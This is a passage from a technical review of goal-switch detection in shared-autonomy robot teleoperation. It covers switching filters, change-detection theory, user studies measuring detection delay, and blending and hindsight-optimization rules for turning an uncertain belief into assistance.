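| 3 | 1.000 | 0.403 | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.809 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.307 | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.720 |
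| 5 | 0.999 | 0.243 | 0.678 | 0.633 | 0.609 |
| 6 | 0.999 | 0.202 | 0.557 | 0.498 | 0.486 |
| 7 | 0.998 | 0.177 | 0.432 | 0.376 | 0.365 |

The switching filter contains both of the simpler repairs. Near even odds, its prediction multiplies the log-odds by about 1 − 2Δ, which is a leak. When one goal is far ahead, the prediction keeps that goal's probability at or below 1 − Δ, which is a cap. The cap matters when the evidence is strong. If d rises from 0.5 to 2, the switching filter with Δ = 0.1 needs only two inputs, while the leak needs as many as before because the stronger inputs also built up a stronger belief in A. This counts in favour of the switching filter over a plain leak for a robot that sometimes gets very clear inputs.

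Unless Δ is large, the ceiling on the odds is roughly (e^d − 1)(1 − Δ)/Δ. Dividing Δ by ten therefore raises the ceiling about tenfold, which adds at most (log 10)/d steps to the delay, or 4.6 in the example. The actual delays were 3, 7 and 11 steps. Because the delay depends on Δ logarithmically, an error in Δ by a factor of two changes it by only a step or so. An error by a factor of 50, which is easy to make by ignoring the update rate, changes it by several steps.

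The number of goals also affects the delay, because Δ is split among all the goals the user might switch to. With five goals instead of two, and inputs towards B that are equally unlikely under the other four, the filter with Δ = 0.1 takes five steps instead of three.

Weak evidence causes the opposite problem. In the previous section, two objects lying 10° to either side of the hand's path gave average evidence of 0.024 per push. At that steady rate, a filter with Δ = 0.1 never rises above 53% confidence in the user's goal, however long the user pushes, because it discards old evidence about as fast as new evidence arrives. The filter responds quickly, but it can barely detect a switch from evidence this weak, and its confidence stays too low for it to help much.

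### The same inputs by accident

In the example, the filter with Δ = 0.1 changes its estimate after three inputs towards B, whether the user wants B or has slipped three times. For each design in the table, it takes as many stray inputs as deliberate ones to change the estimate.

With noisy input, the fast filter performs worse than the averages suggest. The user from the previous section wants the cup on the left but pushes right by mistake about once in ten pushes. A sideways push changes the log-odds by 1.41. With Δ = 0.1, one forward push followed by one mistaken push to the right puts the plate ahead, even if the filter starts at its highest possible belief in the cup. The forward push carries no evidence, but the prediction step still lowers that belief. Slips this common would make the program change its estimate very often. With Δ = 0.01, starting from the highest belief, the plate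 moves ahead only after three slips in a row, which has a probability of about one in a thousand.

The harm from a false flip depends on how long it lasts. In the noise-free example, a single correct input after the three stray ones puts A ahead again. By then, the arm would hardly have moved at 50 updates a second, but it would have started towards the wrong object at two or three updates a second.

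### The theory of detecting a change

Statisticians have studied this trade-off since early work on factory quality control, where an inspector wants to notice a faulty machine quickly without stopping the line unnecessarily. In *Quickest Change Detection*, Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) describe the version closest to goal switching, which originated with Albert Shiryaev. Observations come from one distribution until an unknown moment and from another afterwards. At each step, the change occurs with probability ρ if it has not already happened. The task is to find the alarm rule with the smallest average delay among all rules whose probability of a false alarm (one before the change) is at most α.

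If the observations before and after the change are independent, the best possible rule is to track the probability p that the change has already happened and to raise the alarm when p crosses a threshold. The update for p is

p̃ = p + (1 − p)ρ

p_new = p̃L / (p̃L + 1 − p̃)

where L is the likelihood ratio of the new observation. This is the switching filter with two goals and no way back. The prediction moves probability from the old goal to the new one but never in the other direction. So the three operations of the switching filter are more than a convenient approximation. For a single switch at an unknown time, with the right models, no other rule gives a shorter average delay at the same rate of false alarms.

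For small α, the average delay of this rule is approximately

|log α| / (D + |log(1 − ρ)|)

D is the evidence per step, d, for observations after the change. The numerator is larger when the program is set to be more cautious about declaring a change. The denominator has one term for the evidence from the observations and one for prior information about how often changes happen.

Veeravalli and Banerjee also simulated a case with the same D = 0.5 and ρ = 0.01 as the two-goal example, but with noisy observations. The thresholds below follow from the settings they report.

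| Alarm when p reaches | False alarms | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12.2% | 6.9 |
| 0.9 | 5.9% | 8.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.56% | 13.9 |
| 0.999 | 0.056% | 18.6 |
| 0.99999 | 0.00056% | 27.6 |

At the lower end of the table, each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds about four and a half steps to the delay, as the formula predicts. The formula is less accurate for the delay itself, giving 10.2 steps instead of 13.9 at 0.56% false alarms. Veeravalli and Banerjee warn that it can be inaccurate unless false alarms are very rare. A designer can rely on it more for comparing settings than for predicting how long a user will wait.

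In the example, the denominator's two terms are D = 0.5 and |log(1 − ρ)| = 0.01, so almost all the detection speed comes from the inputs. Doubling the evidence per step, through a better observation model or a better choice of control mode, roughly halves the delay at the same rate of false alarms, which no choice of Δ can do. In another of their illustrations, the change is one hundredth as informative, with D = 0.005, and detection takes around 500 observations. If the inputs reveal nothing, because both objects lie in the same direction or the user is changing modes, only the prior term is left. With ρ = 0.01 and a 5% allowance for false alarms, the rule would then wait about 300 steps and raise the alarm based on elapsed time alone.

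Joystick inputs are not independent, so the exact result doesn't strictly apply. Tartakovsky and Veeravalli proved in 2005 that Shiryaev's rule is still the best in the limit of very rare false alarms for a much wider class of observations, as long as the average evidence per step settles to a constant fast enough. *Asymptotic Bayesian Theory of Quickest Change Detection for Hidden Markov Models* (2016) extends this to observations generated by a hidden Markov model. A person at a joystick may break even the weaker condition, because people adjust their inputs to what the robot does. If the arm keeps pulling towards the cup, the man may push harder or he may hesitate, so the evidence per step depends on the robot's current belief about his goal.

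A false alarm also has different consequences in shared autonomy, because the program keeps running after the alarm, whereas Shiryaev's problem ends there. The next few inputs can undo a mistake, which is a reason to tolerate more false flips than a factory inspector would, at least where the robot gives only gentle help.

A second classical test, the cumulative sum test (CuSum), applies when nothing is known about when the change will come. It adds up the log-likelihood ratios in favour of a change, resets the sum to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises the alarm when the sum passes a threshold. Among tests with the same average time between false alarms, it has the shortest worst-case delay. For two goals, CuSum is the same calculation as a fixed-goal filter with a cap. Let W be the distance between the capped log-odds and their cap. Each input towards B increases W, and the cap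 stops W from falling below zero. With a cap of 0.95, B takes the lead when W passes log 19. So with two goals, the cap keeps a program from becoming overconfident and also has CuSum's proof of shortest worst-case delay, which the leak lacks.

### Subtasks and their order

In Jain and Argall's transition model, a switch is equally likely at any time and to any goal. That may be the best available guess when users change their minds, but a designer can make a better one when the task has steps. Researchers in assisted teleoperation were doing this long before the recent work on shared autonomy.

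*Motion Intention Recognition in Robot Assisted Applications* (Aarno and Kragic, 2007) describes an early system by Li and colleagues in which a person traced a sine curve with a robot's help. A hidden Markov model estimated whether the person was doing nothing, following the curve or leaving it. The program used this estimate to turn on or off a virtual fixture, a software guide that makes it easier to move along a set path than away from it. The hidden state was therefore an activity, and a switch meant that the user no longer wanted the guide, perhaps to get round an obstacle. *Online Intention Recognition for Computer-Assisted Teleoperation* (Stefanov, Peer and Buss, 2010) uses a hidden Markov model on touch and force data to distinguish the phases of an object-manipulation task while the operator works.

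Aarno and Kragic's system has two layers. In the lower layer, a separate hidden Markov model for each basic movement, such as an arc or a line in a certain direction, scores how well the recent motion fits. The upper layer is another hidden Markov model, with one state per subtask, that takes the best-scoring movement as its input. In one of their tasks, the same arc occurs after the first line and again after the second. The lower layer can't tell these two subtasks apart because the motion is identical, but the upper layer's transition model can, based on what came before.

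The lower layer had the same problem as a fixed-goal filter. Evidence from an earlier movement still affects the scores, and the right model for the new movement may have scored so low that it never recovers. Aarno and Kragic therefore detect the change and restart the models. They run a CuSum test on the score of the leading model and raise an alarm when that score drops sharply. Two settings, a drift and a threshold, trade robustness against delay. After an alarm, the program estimates that the change happened at the last moment the sum was zero, and restarts all the models from there using the inputs it has stored since.

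This restart has an advantage over the filters in the table. When the capped filter puts B ahead after six inputs, it gives B a probability of only 51%, because those inputs were used to cancel the old belief. A program that resets to even odds as of the switch and replays the same six inputs reaches log-odds of 3 for B, or 95%. The delay is the same, but the program can then help at once, with B well ahead. But if the alarm was false, the program gives the wrong goal a high probability.

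The two-layer model was trained on three recorded runs in which a person guided a robot arm by hand along lines and arcs. When the person then did the same movements in an order that had not occurred in training, the model still found the right sequence of subtasks, but with a marked delay at two of the changes. It had learned low probabilities for those transitions, so it needed more evidence to detect them. In the two-goal example, lowering the switch probability from 0.1 to 0.001 raised the delay from 3 inputs to 11. A transition model that has learned a routine detects the switches in that routine faster and all others more slowly, including every change of mind. Three runs by one person are too little data to establish which transitions that person is unlikely to make.

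Grouping the hidden states can also help the program ignore differences that don't matter. *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (2020) uses grasps as the hidden states and groups all the grasps of one object into a class. A designer could then make transitions likely within a class and rare between classes, so that a user who tries a cup by its handle and then by its rim doesn't trigger a search for a new goal.

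### When a subtask ends

A fixed switch probability Δ is too high in the middle of a reach, when few people change goals, and too low at the end. A better transition model makes Δ depend on what has just happened, such as the gripper opening.

In the two-goal example with Δ = 0.01, suppose the program receives a signal that A is complete and raises the probability of moving from A to B to 0.9 for that one step. Its belief in A then drops from 98.5% to about 10% before the user touches the joystick, which removes the delay. If the signal is wrong, perhaps because the cup slipped out of the gripper and the user wants to try again, the program needs five inputs to make A the more probable goal again. That is still fewer than the seven it needs after an unannounced switch. A completion signal can therefore be worth using even when it is sometimes wrong.

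In Li and colleagues' system, each movement model had an end state, and probability that reached it flowed equally to the starting states of all the models. The system therefore predicted a new movement when the old one ended. In Fu and colleagues' system, a language model proposes goals using a list of finished and rejected ones. It runs less often than the control loop, so a goal missing from its current proposals cannot be considered until the next run at the earliest. Between runs, the belief update has no switch probability, and only the cap limits how long an old goal can dominate.

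### How long a subtask lasts

Even without a completion signal, the time a user has spent on a subtask can help predict when they will finish, but a hidden Markov model can't use it. Few real subtasks have durations that follow the model's formula, which gives a stay of m steps a probability of (1 − Δ)^(m−1) × Δ. This probability is largest at m = 1, so the most likely duration is one step, whatever the mean. The formula also implies that someone who has worked on a subtask for a minute is no more likely to finish in the next second than someone who has just begun.

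A hidden semi-Markov model replaces this formula with an explicit distribution of durations for each state. The switch probability then depends on the time already spent:

h(m) = P(duration = m) / P(duration ≥ m)

If a reach takes between 40 and 60 steps, with each length equally likely, h is zero up to step 39, 1/21 at step 40, 1/11 at step 50 and 1 at step 60. An ordinary hidden Markov model with the same mean would use 1/50 throughout. Knowing how long reaches take is most useful when the user's inputs carry little information about the goal, because the prior term in the formula then largely determines the delay. Using this knowledge takes some extra computation, because the program has to keep a probability for every combination of goal and elapsed time (120 for two goals and 60 steps).

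This model is dangerous if applied literally. If h is zero until step 40, the model assigns zero probability to a user changing his mind at step 10, and no joystick input can raise that probability before step 40. The model needs a duration or completion term for switches that follow a finished subtask, and a separate small constant probability for changes of mind, which keeps the probability of every goal above zero.

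Tanwani and Calinon (2017), in *A Generative Model for Intention Recognition and Manipulation Assistance in Teleoperation*, learned a hidden semi-Markov model from an operator's demonstrations and used it to help operators reach a movable target and open a valve with a Baxter, a two-armed research robot. Operators did better with this help, but the model's state durations may have contributed little to the improvement. The system had two modes, which *Small Variance Asymptotics for Non-Parametric Online Robot Learning* (2016) explains in more detail. While the operator was steering, the model corrected the arm based on the operator's current position, without using timing. The time-dependent mode was for when communication broke down and the robot had to continue alone. The robot therefore used timing to continue a task without user input, not to detect a change in the user's goal sooner.

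## How well systems and people detect a switch

The delays in the two-goal example were calculated. Measuring the delay with a real user is harder because the experimenter has to know when the user changed goal, and people rarely say. Some researchers have told users when to switch, or had them press a button when they did. Most of these researchers then reported success rates, task times or averages over each trial, but not the delay.

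### People watching a robot arm

Jain and Argall first tested how well people could infer a robot arm's goal from its motion. An expert used a joystick to record 30 arm movements across eight table layouts, each with two to four possible goals. The arm went to a single goal in 22 of the movements and switched goals partway through the other eight, one per layout. Twelve people who had never operated a robot arm watched it replay all 30 movements and said which object it was heading for. They could change their answer at any time or say "not sure".

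Four inference methods processed the same movements: the older distance rule, called amnesic because it ignores the past; the memory-based method; and two versions of Jain and Argall's switching filter, one using only distance and the other using both distance and direction.

The observers were right more often than wrong, but they were often unsure. When the arm changed goals, they were right less of the time and wrong more of the time, but the share of "not sure" stayed the same. The programs' share of uncertain time didn't change either. So a switch doesn't reliably increase doubt. For a while, the arm still seems to be pursuing the old goal, so a rule that withholds help when the belief is uncertain gives less protection after a switch than one might expect.

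The two-source filter was right more often than the people were. Jain and Argall suggest this is because people would rather admit doubt than be wrong. The procedure also delayed the people's answers, because an observer had to notice the turn and name the new object before the experimenter pressed a button. Jain and Argall write that the observers changed their answers quickly but give no times, so the study doesn't provide a human detection delay for programs to match.

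The idea of modelling these judgements with a changing goal comes from cognitive science. In 2009, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum fitted models to people's judgements about an agent's goal, some of which allowed the goal to change. Jain and Argall took their model of the user as noisily rational from that work.

### Switching on request

In Jain and Argall's second study, participants steered the arm themselves with a three-axis joystick. Three of the four tasks were to fetch objects, and the fourth was to pour from a container and then put it in a dish rack. Participants completed every goal in each task, then did one more trial per task in which they changed goals on the way and pressed a button to mark the change. This makes 48 time-stamped switches across the 12 participants. All four methods ran during these trials without affecting the arm. Participants then repeated everything with assistance,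 once for each version of the switching filter.

The researchers used three measures of inference:

- The share of time correct and confident counts the moments when the program rated the user's goal as most likely and its confidence was above 30%. Confidence is the gap between the two highest probabilities, so with two goals the leader needs more than 65%.
- Log-loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the program gives to the user's true goal at each moment. It is 0 for a perfect program and 0.69 for one that always gives two goals even odds. It grows without limit as the program becomes more certain of the wrong goal.
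- Assistance onset is the time at which confidence first passes the 30% threshold and help begins.

The amnesic method was correct and confident significantly less of the time than the other three methods (p < 0.001). Among those three, the memory-based method did best when the goal stayed the same and the two-source filter did best when it changed, but neither lead was significant. The two-source filter did, however, have significantly lower log-loss on trials where the goal changed (p < 0.01). On those trials, the memory-based method often gave a high probability to the wrong object after the change.

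The memory-based method gets stuck because of how it scores goals. If it penalizes paths by their length, each goal's score is how much closer the hand is to it now than at the start. After the hand has moved 30 cm closer to the cup, the plate scores higher only when the hand's progress towards it since the start exceeds its progress towards the cup.

Help began later in trials with a change of goal for every method except the memory-based one, which also had the earliest onset overall. But Jain and Argall report when help first began in a trial, on a normalized scale, and that may have been before the switch. The onset times therefore don't measure how quickly a method detected the switch. The memory-based method may have seemed unaffected because it often became confident before the participant changed goals.

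Assistance from either version of the filter shortened the tasks and reduced mode switches compared with unassisted steering (p < 0.001). The two-source version was also faster than the distance-only one (p < 0.05). Jain and Argall conclude that both versions recovered from a goal switch early enough to be useful. That is plausible, but at least two thirds of the trials had no goal switch, so the overall average could improve even if the help after a switch was poor.

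In his doctoral dissertation, *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics*, Jain (2019) extended the second study to 24 people without motor impairments and six intended users of such arms. Four of the six had spinal cord injuries, one had muscular dystrophy and one had cerebral palsy. Half of each group used the joystick and half used a sip-and-puff device. Jain fitted the rationality index β to each person.

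After a switch, the two-source filter had significantly lower log-loss than the memory-based method among unimpaired users of both devices (p < 0.01) and impaired users of the sip-and-puff device (p < 0.05). Its log-loss was also lower among impaired joystick users, but not significantly. Every method had higher log-loss when the goal changed (p < 0.001). For impaired users, goals were often harder to infer from the joystick than from the sip-and-puff device, perhaps because tremor or limited hand movement made the joystick signal noisier. Jain had expected the opposite, since the sip-and-puff device gives only one dimension of control at a time. With only three impaired users per device, this difference may reflect the individuals more than the devices. Even so, it is a reason to be cautious about tuning a switching filter only on able-bodied joystick users, as most studies do.

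### How an average hides the delay

In the two-goal example, the user pursues goal A for 20 steps and then goal B for 30. A program is correct at any step where it rates the user's current goal as the more likely one.

| Filter | Detection delay | Correct, 50-step trial | Correct, 200-step trial | Log-loss, 50 steps with switch | Log-loss, 50 steps without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-goal | 21 steps | 60% | 90% | 1.99 | 0.03 |
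| Δ = 0.01 | 7 steps | 88% | 97% | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Δ = 0.1 | 3 steps | 96% | 99% | 0.22 | 0.17 |

In the 200-step trial, the user again switches after step 20 and stays with B to the end. The fixed-goal filter takes just as long to detect the switch as before, but its accuracy rises from 60% to 90% because the longer trial has more easy steps at the end. Accuracy also depends on how many trials include a switch. If eight of 30 trials include one, as in Jain and Argall's recordings, and every trial lasts 50 steps, the fixed-goal filter is correct 89% of the time.

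Log-loss is better at exposing confident errors, but it doesn't measure delay either. In the trial with a switch, the two switching filters have similar log-loss, although one takes more than twice as long to respond. Over the same mix of 30 trials, the slower filter has the lower log-loss, 0.11 against 0.18, because the faster one never assigns a very high probability to any goal. Jain and Argall avoided this problem by analysing trials with and without a change separately.

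The timing of errors within a trial also matters. A program that is wrong for six steps in a row after a switch has the same accuracy as one that is wrong on six isolated steps across the trial. The first has a detection delay, which a designer would fix by raising Δ, and the second has jitter, which a designer would fix by lowering it.

### Experiments that control when the goal changes

Participants don't need to press a button to mark a goal change if the experimenter decides when it happens. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) played an audio prompt to switch when the robot reached an invisible line across the workspace. Twelve people steered an arm to grasp stationery, sometimes keeping one goal, sometimes switching once, and sometimes switching to another object and then back. The program used a fixed-goal filter,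 but part of its observation model compared only the latest command with each goal to respond faster.

The researchers measured disagreement as one minus the average cosine between the person's commands and the robot's. Ordinary shared autonomy didn't reduce disagreement compared with no assistance, and it increased disagreement when people went back and forth. Chen and colleagues attribute this to poor communication, and disagreement did fall when they made the arm's resistance signal the robot's intended direction. A lag in the robot's estimate of the goal could also have contributed. In the two-goal example, the fixed-goal filter never ranks B first if a user spends 20 steps on A, ten on B and then returns to A. All the conditions used the same filter, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The researchers knew the time of every switch from the prompts, but they didn't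 report how long the program took to follow.

*Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) describes a similar test with a monkey that controlled a robot through a brain–machine interface, which turns recorded brain activity into commands. When the robot had covered about 40–60% of the distance to the target, the target jumped to another position. The paper reports success rates for 1,786 trials, about half of them with assistance. In one example, the monkey changed course at the last moment, when the program's confidence was already high, and the program overrode its command. Some trials had no jump, so that the monkey wouldn't come to expect one. These trials could have shown how often the program detected a switch that hadn't happened, but the analysis leaves them out.

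In *A Bayesian-Based Approach to Human Operator Intent Recognition* (2021), Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues had four experienced operators drive a simulated mobile robot between inspection points. Three of the four scenarios included a deliberate change of goal. Their switching filter, with Δ = 0.2, used the angle to each goal and the length of the drivable path to it. They compared it with Jain and Argall's distance-only filter and an older confidence rule. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

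| Scenario | Path-and-angle filter | Distance-only filter | Confidence rule | Path-and-angle filter plus click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change midway | 85.3% | 61.6% | 89.1% | – |
| No change, goals behind obstacles | 94.0% | 17.9% | 54.0% | – |
| Three goals in sequence | 67.7% | 56.5% | 54.6% | 91.5% |
| Two random goals out of five | 65.0% | 33.3% | 57.6% | 95.6% |

The worst result in the table came from the second scenario, in which the operator wanted the same goal throughout. The distance-only filter was wrong 82% of the time because another goal was closer in a straight line. The layout also caused some of the errors in the third scenario, where the robot started out facing a goal that the operator didn't want first. Readers can't tell such errors from slow detection by accuracy alone.

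The distance-only filter's log-loss was above 13 in the last two scenarios, so it typically gave the true goal a probability of about one in a million. A switching filter with three goals and Δ = 0.1 begins every step with at least 5% on each goal, so a single distance reading must have cut that by a factor of tens of thousands. Jain and Argall designed their likelihood for an arm with a reach of one metre, and it probably becomes far too sharp over driving distances. The switch probability limits the influence of earlier readings, but it can't correct a likelihood that is this overconfident about the current one.

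The last column is the closest thing in this literature to a comparison between asking users for their goal and inferring it. Operators could click on their goal on a map, which gave it a probability of 95%, falling to 35% over ten seconds. This raised accuracy by 24 percentage points in one scenario and 31 in the other. Some of that gain is automatic, because the click gave the program the answer, and Panagopoulos and colleagues didn't measure how much time or attention clicking took. Still, for someone already using a map and a mouse, clicking once per change of goal seems to take little effort and would avoid most of the errors.

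A person can also signal a switch by pushing the robot itself. In *A Dynamical System Approach to Task-Adaptation in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Khoramshahi and Billard compare the robot's intended velocity with its actual velocity while someone is guiding it, and shift its motion to whichever known task matches best. In one demonstration of this approach, about three seconds of guidance were enough. The effort required depends on how quickly the robot adapts and how stiffly it resists. Pushing gives clear evidence about direction, but many people who would want a robot arm on their wheelchair aren't strong enough to push one.

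### Time to the first correct prediction

*GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent timings, from a test of a program that finds graspable objects in a camera image and updates the probability that each is the target as the robot's hand moves. One operator used a remote-controlled arm to make tea, fetch medicine and pack belongings into a bag, in 20 steps altogether. The program later processed recordings of these tasks with their original timing. On average, it took 3.7 seconds to reach the first sustained correct prediction, which came 49.6 seconds before the operator first tried to grasp the object. After that, the prediction was right for 96.4% of the remaining time.

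These results are good, but they don't show how well the program detects a switch. The operator had a prescribed object for each step, and the program began each step afresh, so it had no old belief to overcome. The 3.7 seconds also exclude image processing, which took another 4.9 seconds on average. The operator held the arm still for ten seconds before each step to let this finish. A user who switched to another object already among the program's candidates would not have to wait for image processing again, but the experiment didn't test this.

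The head start was long partly because the operator worked slowly, watching through cameras with the arm's speed limited for safety. In three of the 20 steps, the time to a correct prediction was 0.0 seconds, so the program had the right object before the hand had moved. One of these was a tea bag among two similar ones, and there the prediction was right for only 67.4% of the time that followed. A lucky first guess counts as instant detection under this measure. The measure also can't guide a program while it is running, because only the experimenter knows which prediction is correct. Because no assistance was active, the test doesn't show how the robot's help might affect the operator's movements.

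### Sudden movements as a sign of a switch

A program could also look for the switch itself instead of waiting for one goal to overtake another. Bowman and Zhang (2025), in *Human Motion Intent Inferencing in Teleoperation Through a SINDy Paradigm*, treat the operator's hand as moving in three ways at once:

dX = μ dt + σ dW + β dP

X is the hand's position along one axis. The first term is a steady drift towards the goal, the second is continuous random jitter, and the third is a series of sudden jumps. To separate jumps from jitter, they look at high powers of the hand's movement from one moment to the next. Raising movements to the fourth or sixth power makes rare large ones count far more than frequent small ones. If M₄ and M₆ are the averages of these powers per unit of time, the size of the jumps (as a variance) and their rate λ are

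jump variance = M₆ / (5M₄), λ = M₄ / (3 × jump variance²)

The program flags extreme values as possible goal switches. SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) then fits an equation with as few terms as possible to describe how the operator moves.

Bowman and Zhang applied this to 600 recorded hand movements by 25 operators, from three earlier studies. In 360 recordings the operator had one goal, and in the other 240 the operator picked something up in one place and put it down in another. The program detected an average of 16.6 jumps per pick-and-place recording, but also 10.5 per single-goal recording, so most jumps can't be goal switches. In the pick-and-place task, the mode that chooses between known goals changed its estimate about 29 times per recording, compared with about 12 for a rule that picks the nearest goal. Picking up an object and putting it down should require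 only one change, or a few if the first grasp fails.

The recordings have no independent record of when operators changed goals, so Bowman and Zhang couldn't measure the detection delay or the rate of false alarms. They tested how well the fitted equations predict the hand's position 50 milliseconds ahead, and the SINDy models did better than a standard fit that used the nearest goal. But a hand moves so little in 50 milliseconds that a program can predict its next position well while being wrong about its destination. Bowman and Zhang also suggest that some jumps may indicate confusion or frustration. Jumps could still be useful as weak extra evidence, combined with the direction the hand moves afterwards.

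### Actions and missions

Whether a user has switched depends on what counts as a goal. *I See What You Want* (Jia, Qu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the current action, such as picking up an apple, from the mission it serves, such as putting the apple on a plate. Moving the apple towards the plate after grasping it is a new action within the same mission. If a user is clearing a table, going for the plate before the cup is a new action but perhaps not a new mission. A program that tracks both could keep helping with the mission while it revises its estimate of the action.

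Their program, a vision-language model fine-tuned on 5,500 recorded robot episodes, receives a few camera frames and a list of completed actions, then describes the current action and the mission in words. The researchers score each description by its similarity to the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. When an action began, both scores were 0.776. When it was 95% complete, they had risen only to 0.855 for the action and 0.849 for the mission. Most of the score therefore comes from what is on the table and what the operator has already done, and watching the movement adds fairly little. This information helps predict the next step of a routine but is much less useful when someone departs from it, because the scene looks the same before and after a change of mind.

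This test also leaves out the hardest part of the task, which is noticing that the old action has ended, because the frames begin exactly where the annotation marks the start of a new one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess this. In their experiments on a real arm, the images began when the operator last took control, and the operator had to approve the predicted mission before the robot continued. Each prediction took 0.7 to 0.8 seconds. They add that with delays above two seconds the inferred intent can lag behind the robot, since many actions last only a few seconds. That figure covers only computing time, though, and a detection delay would also include the time before the images show a change.

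### What a proper test would record

Testing detection requires a time for the switch that doesn't come from the joystick. A button press gives one, but people may press the button before or after they start to steer differently, and someone with limited hand movement may have to let go of the joystick to press it. An audio prompt gives an exact time for the instruction, but the person's reaction time adds a delay that the detection program can't avoid. Using both on some trials would show how much the two times differ. Prompted switches are probably also more clear-cut than real ones, which may start with hesitation, so a test should include some switches that participants choose for themselves.

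From that moment, the test should record how many seconds pass before the new goal becomes the most likely one, and how many pass before confidence is high enough for the program to help with it. In the two-goal example with Δ = 0.1, B leads after three inputs and passes Jain and Argall's 30% threshold after four. The gap is wider for a filter whose estimate changes more slowly. Some switches will still be undetected when the trial ends, and leaving them out of the average would make the slowest programs look faster than they are.

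Trials without a switch are just as important, since they show how often the program abandons a goal that the user still wants. Veeravalli and Banerjee's theory compares detectors by their delay at the same rate of false alarms. Experimenters could do the same here by adjusting each filter until it makes, say, one false switch per minute of steering toward an unchanged goal, including ordinary slips, and then comparing delays. Otherwise, a program can achieve a shorter delay just by switching on weaker evidence.

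The experimenters should also vary the time spent on the old goal, from a second or two to half a minute, to test whether only the fixed-goal filter's delay keeps growing with that time. They should also run each program with the assistance on, since the robot's help affects the user's inputs. Much of the analysis could start with existing data. Jain and Argall's 48 button presses, with four methods running during each trial, would be enough for a first estimate of the delay in seconds.

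## Turning an uncertain belief into help

Suppose the man may have switched from the cup to the plate, and the program now gives the plate a 60% probability. The arm still has to move in the next fiftieth of a second. Under predict-then-blend, the program picks the likeliest goal and sets the strength of its help according to its confidence. Under hindsight optimization, it chooses the movement with the lowest expected cost over all the goals. Both rules use the same belief, so both go wrong when it lags behind the man's actual goal, but they move the arm differently until it catches up.

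### Predict, then blend

Predict-then-blend takes a weighted average of the user's and the robot's commands, where the assistance weight α is the robot's share. Dragan and Srinivasa offered this average in 2013 as a common description of many older methods. For example, a system that takes over at some trigger switches α from 0 to 1. In *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015), Trautman called the weighted average a de facto standard and noted that much of the literature consisted of new heuristics for setting the weights. Fu and colleagues still described it as the standard approach in 2026.

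Jain and Argall use a simple ramp. When the confidence C, the gap between the two highest probabilities, is below 30%, the robot gives no help, and above 90% it helps with the maximum weight of 0.7. Their printed formula for the range in between, α = 0.7/(0.9 − 0.3) × C, does not join these ends. It gives 0.35 just above the lower threshold and 1.05 at the upper one, which is more than α can be. They describe α as piecewise linear, so they presumably meant

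α = 0.7 × (C − 0.3)/0.6

With two goals, help therefore begins at a belief of 65% and reaches its maximum at 95%.

The maximum exists so that the user always has some say. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a system that caps α at 0.8 for this reason, and whose users can hand control to the robot by letting go of the controls. But if the user and the robot command equal speeds in opposite directions, the hand goes the robot's way whenever α is above 0.5. At 0.8, it does so at 60% of full speed even if the user pushes back at full speed. On Jain and Argall's ramp, α passes 0.5 once the belief passes about 86%. In the two-goal example, the switching filter with Δ = 0.1 never gets above 85.9%, which keeps α at 0.49 or less. This incidentally lets the user overrule the robot, which a cap of 0.8 does not guarantee.

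Averaging two commands can also fail when either command alone would succeed, a problem for which Javdani and colleagues cite Trautman's work. If the man steers left around a bottle and the robot's route to the same cup goes right around it, an equal blend sends the hand into the bottle.

In *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces*, Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee (2013) tested how quickly α should rise. Eight students steered HERB, a two-armed research robot, by moving their own arms in front of a tracking system. Two objects stood within the robot's reach, and each student had to grasp the farther one. In half the tasks, the researchers told the program which object that was. In the other half, the program predicted whichever object was nearer, so it was wrong until the student's input came closer to the right one. Each student tried a timid mode, in which α rose with confidence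 and then levelled off, and an aggressive mode, in which the robot took over completely once confidence passed a threshold.

Wrong predictions added 30.1 seconds to tasks that took about 28 seconds on average. The timid mode was faster when the prediction was wrong, and the aggressive mode was faster when the prediction was right and the object was hard to reach. Dragan and colleagues estimate that aggressive help saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16% of tasks. That figure is rough because the study had eight users and made the errors deliberately persistent. Such errors are still reasonably similar to a goal switch, because the program keeps helping with one object while the user's movements point to another. The students usually preferred the faster mode, but on easy tasks with a correct prediction, some preferred the timid mode although it was slightly slower,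 because they felt more in control. Others followed the aggressive robot's motion without realizing that they were no longer steering.

### Hindsight optimization

A blend gives no help while the program can't tell the cup from the plate, even if both are on the far side of the table and the hand obviously has to cross it. Javdani and colleagues wanted help in that situation too. They describe the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. The state is a pair, (x, g), of the arm's position x and the user's goal g. The program can see x but has to infer g from the user's inputs, here by the maximum-entropy method. Every action of the arm has a cost that depends on the goal, and the program wants the strategy with the lowest expected total cost. (Assistance games, in which a helper doesn't know the objective, lead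 to decision problems of the same kind.)

Solving this exactly is intractable for a real arm, because a strategy has to specify an action for every possible belief as well as every position. Let J_g(π) be the total cost of following strategy π if the user's goal is g. The program doesn't know the goal, so it needs one strategy that does well on average:

V(b) = min over π of E_g[J_g(π)]

where E_g is the average over goals, weighted by the belief b. Hindsight optimization exchanges the minimum and the average:

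V_H(b) = E_g[min over π of J_g(π)]

The approximation lets the program choose a separate strategy for each goal, as if it learned the goal before choosing. For any goal, the strategy chosen for it costs no more than a shared one. Averaging over the goals preserves this inequality, so V_H(b) ≤ V(b). The approximation is therefore optimistic, because it never overestimates the true cost.

Suppose a hand is midway between the cup and the plate, ten steps from each, and each is equally likely to be the goal. Each step costs 1. If the goal were known, the cost would be 10, so V_H is 10. Without any information from the user, the program could go to the cup first, then cross to the plate if the cup was wrong. This would cost either 10 or 30, with an average of 20. The true optimal expected cost is therefore from 10 to 20, and it is close to 10 if the user's inputs soon reveal the goal.

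To choose an action, the program supposes that the goal will be revealed one step from now:

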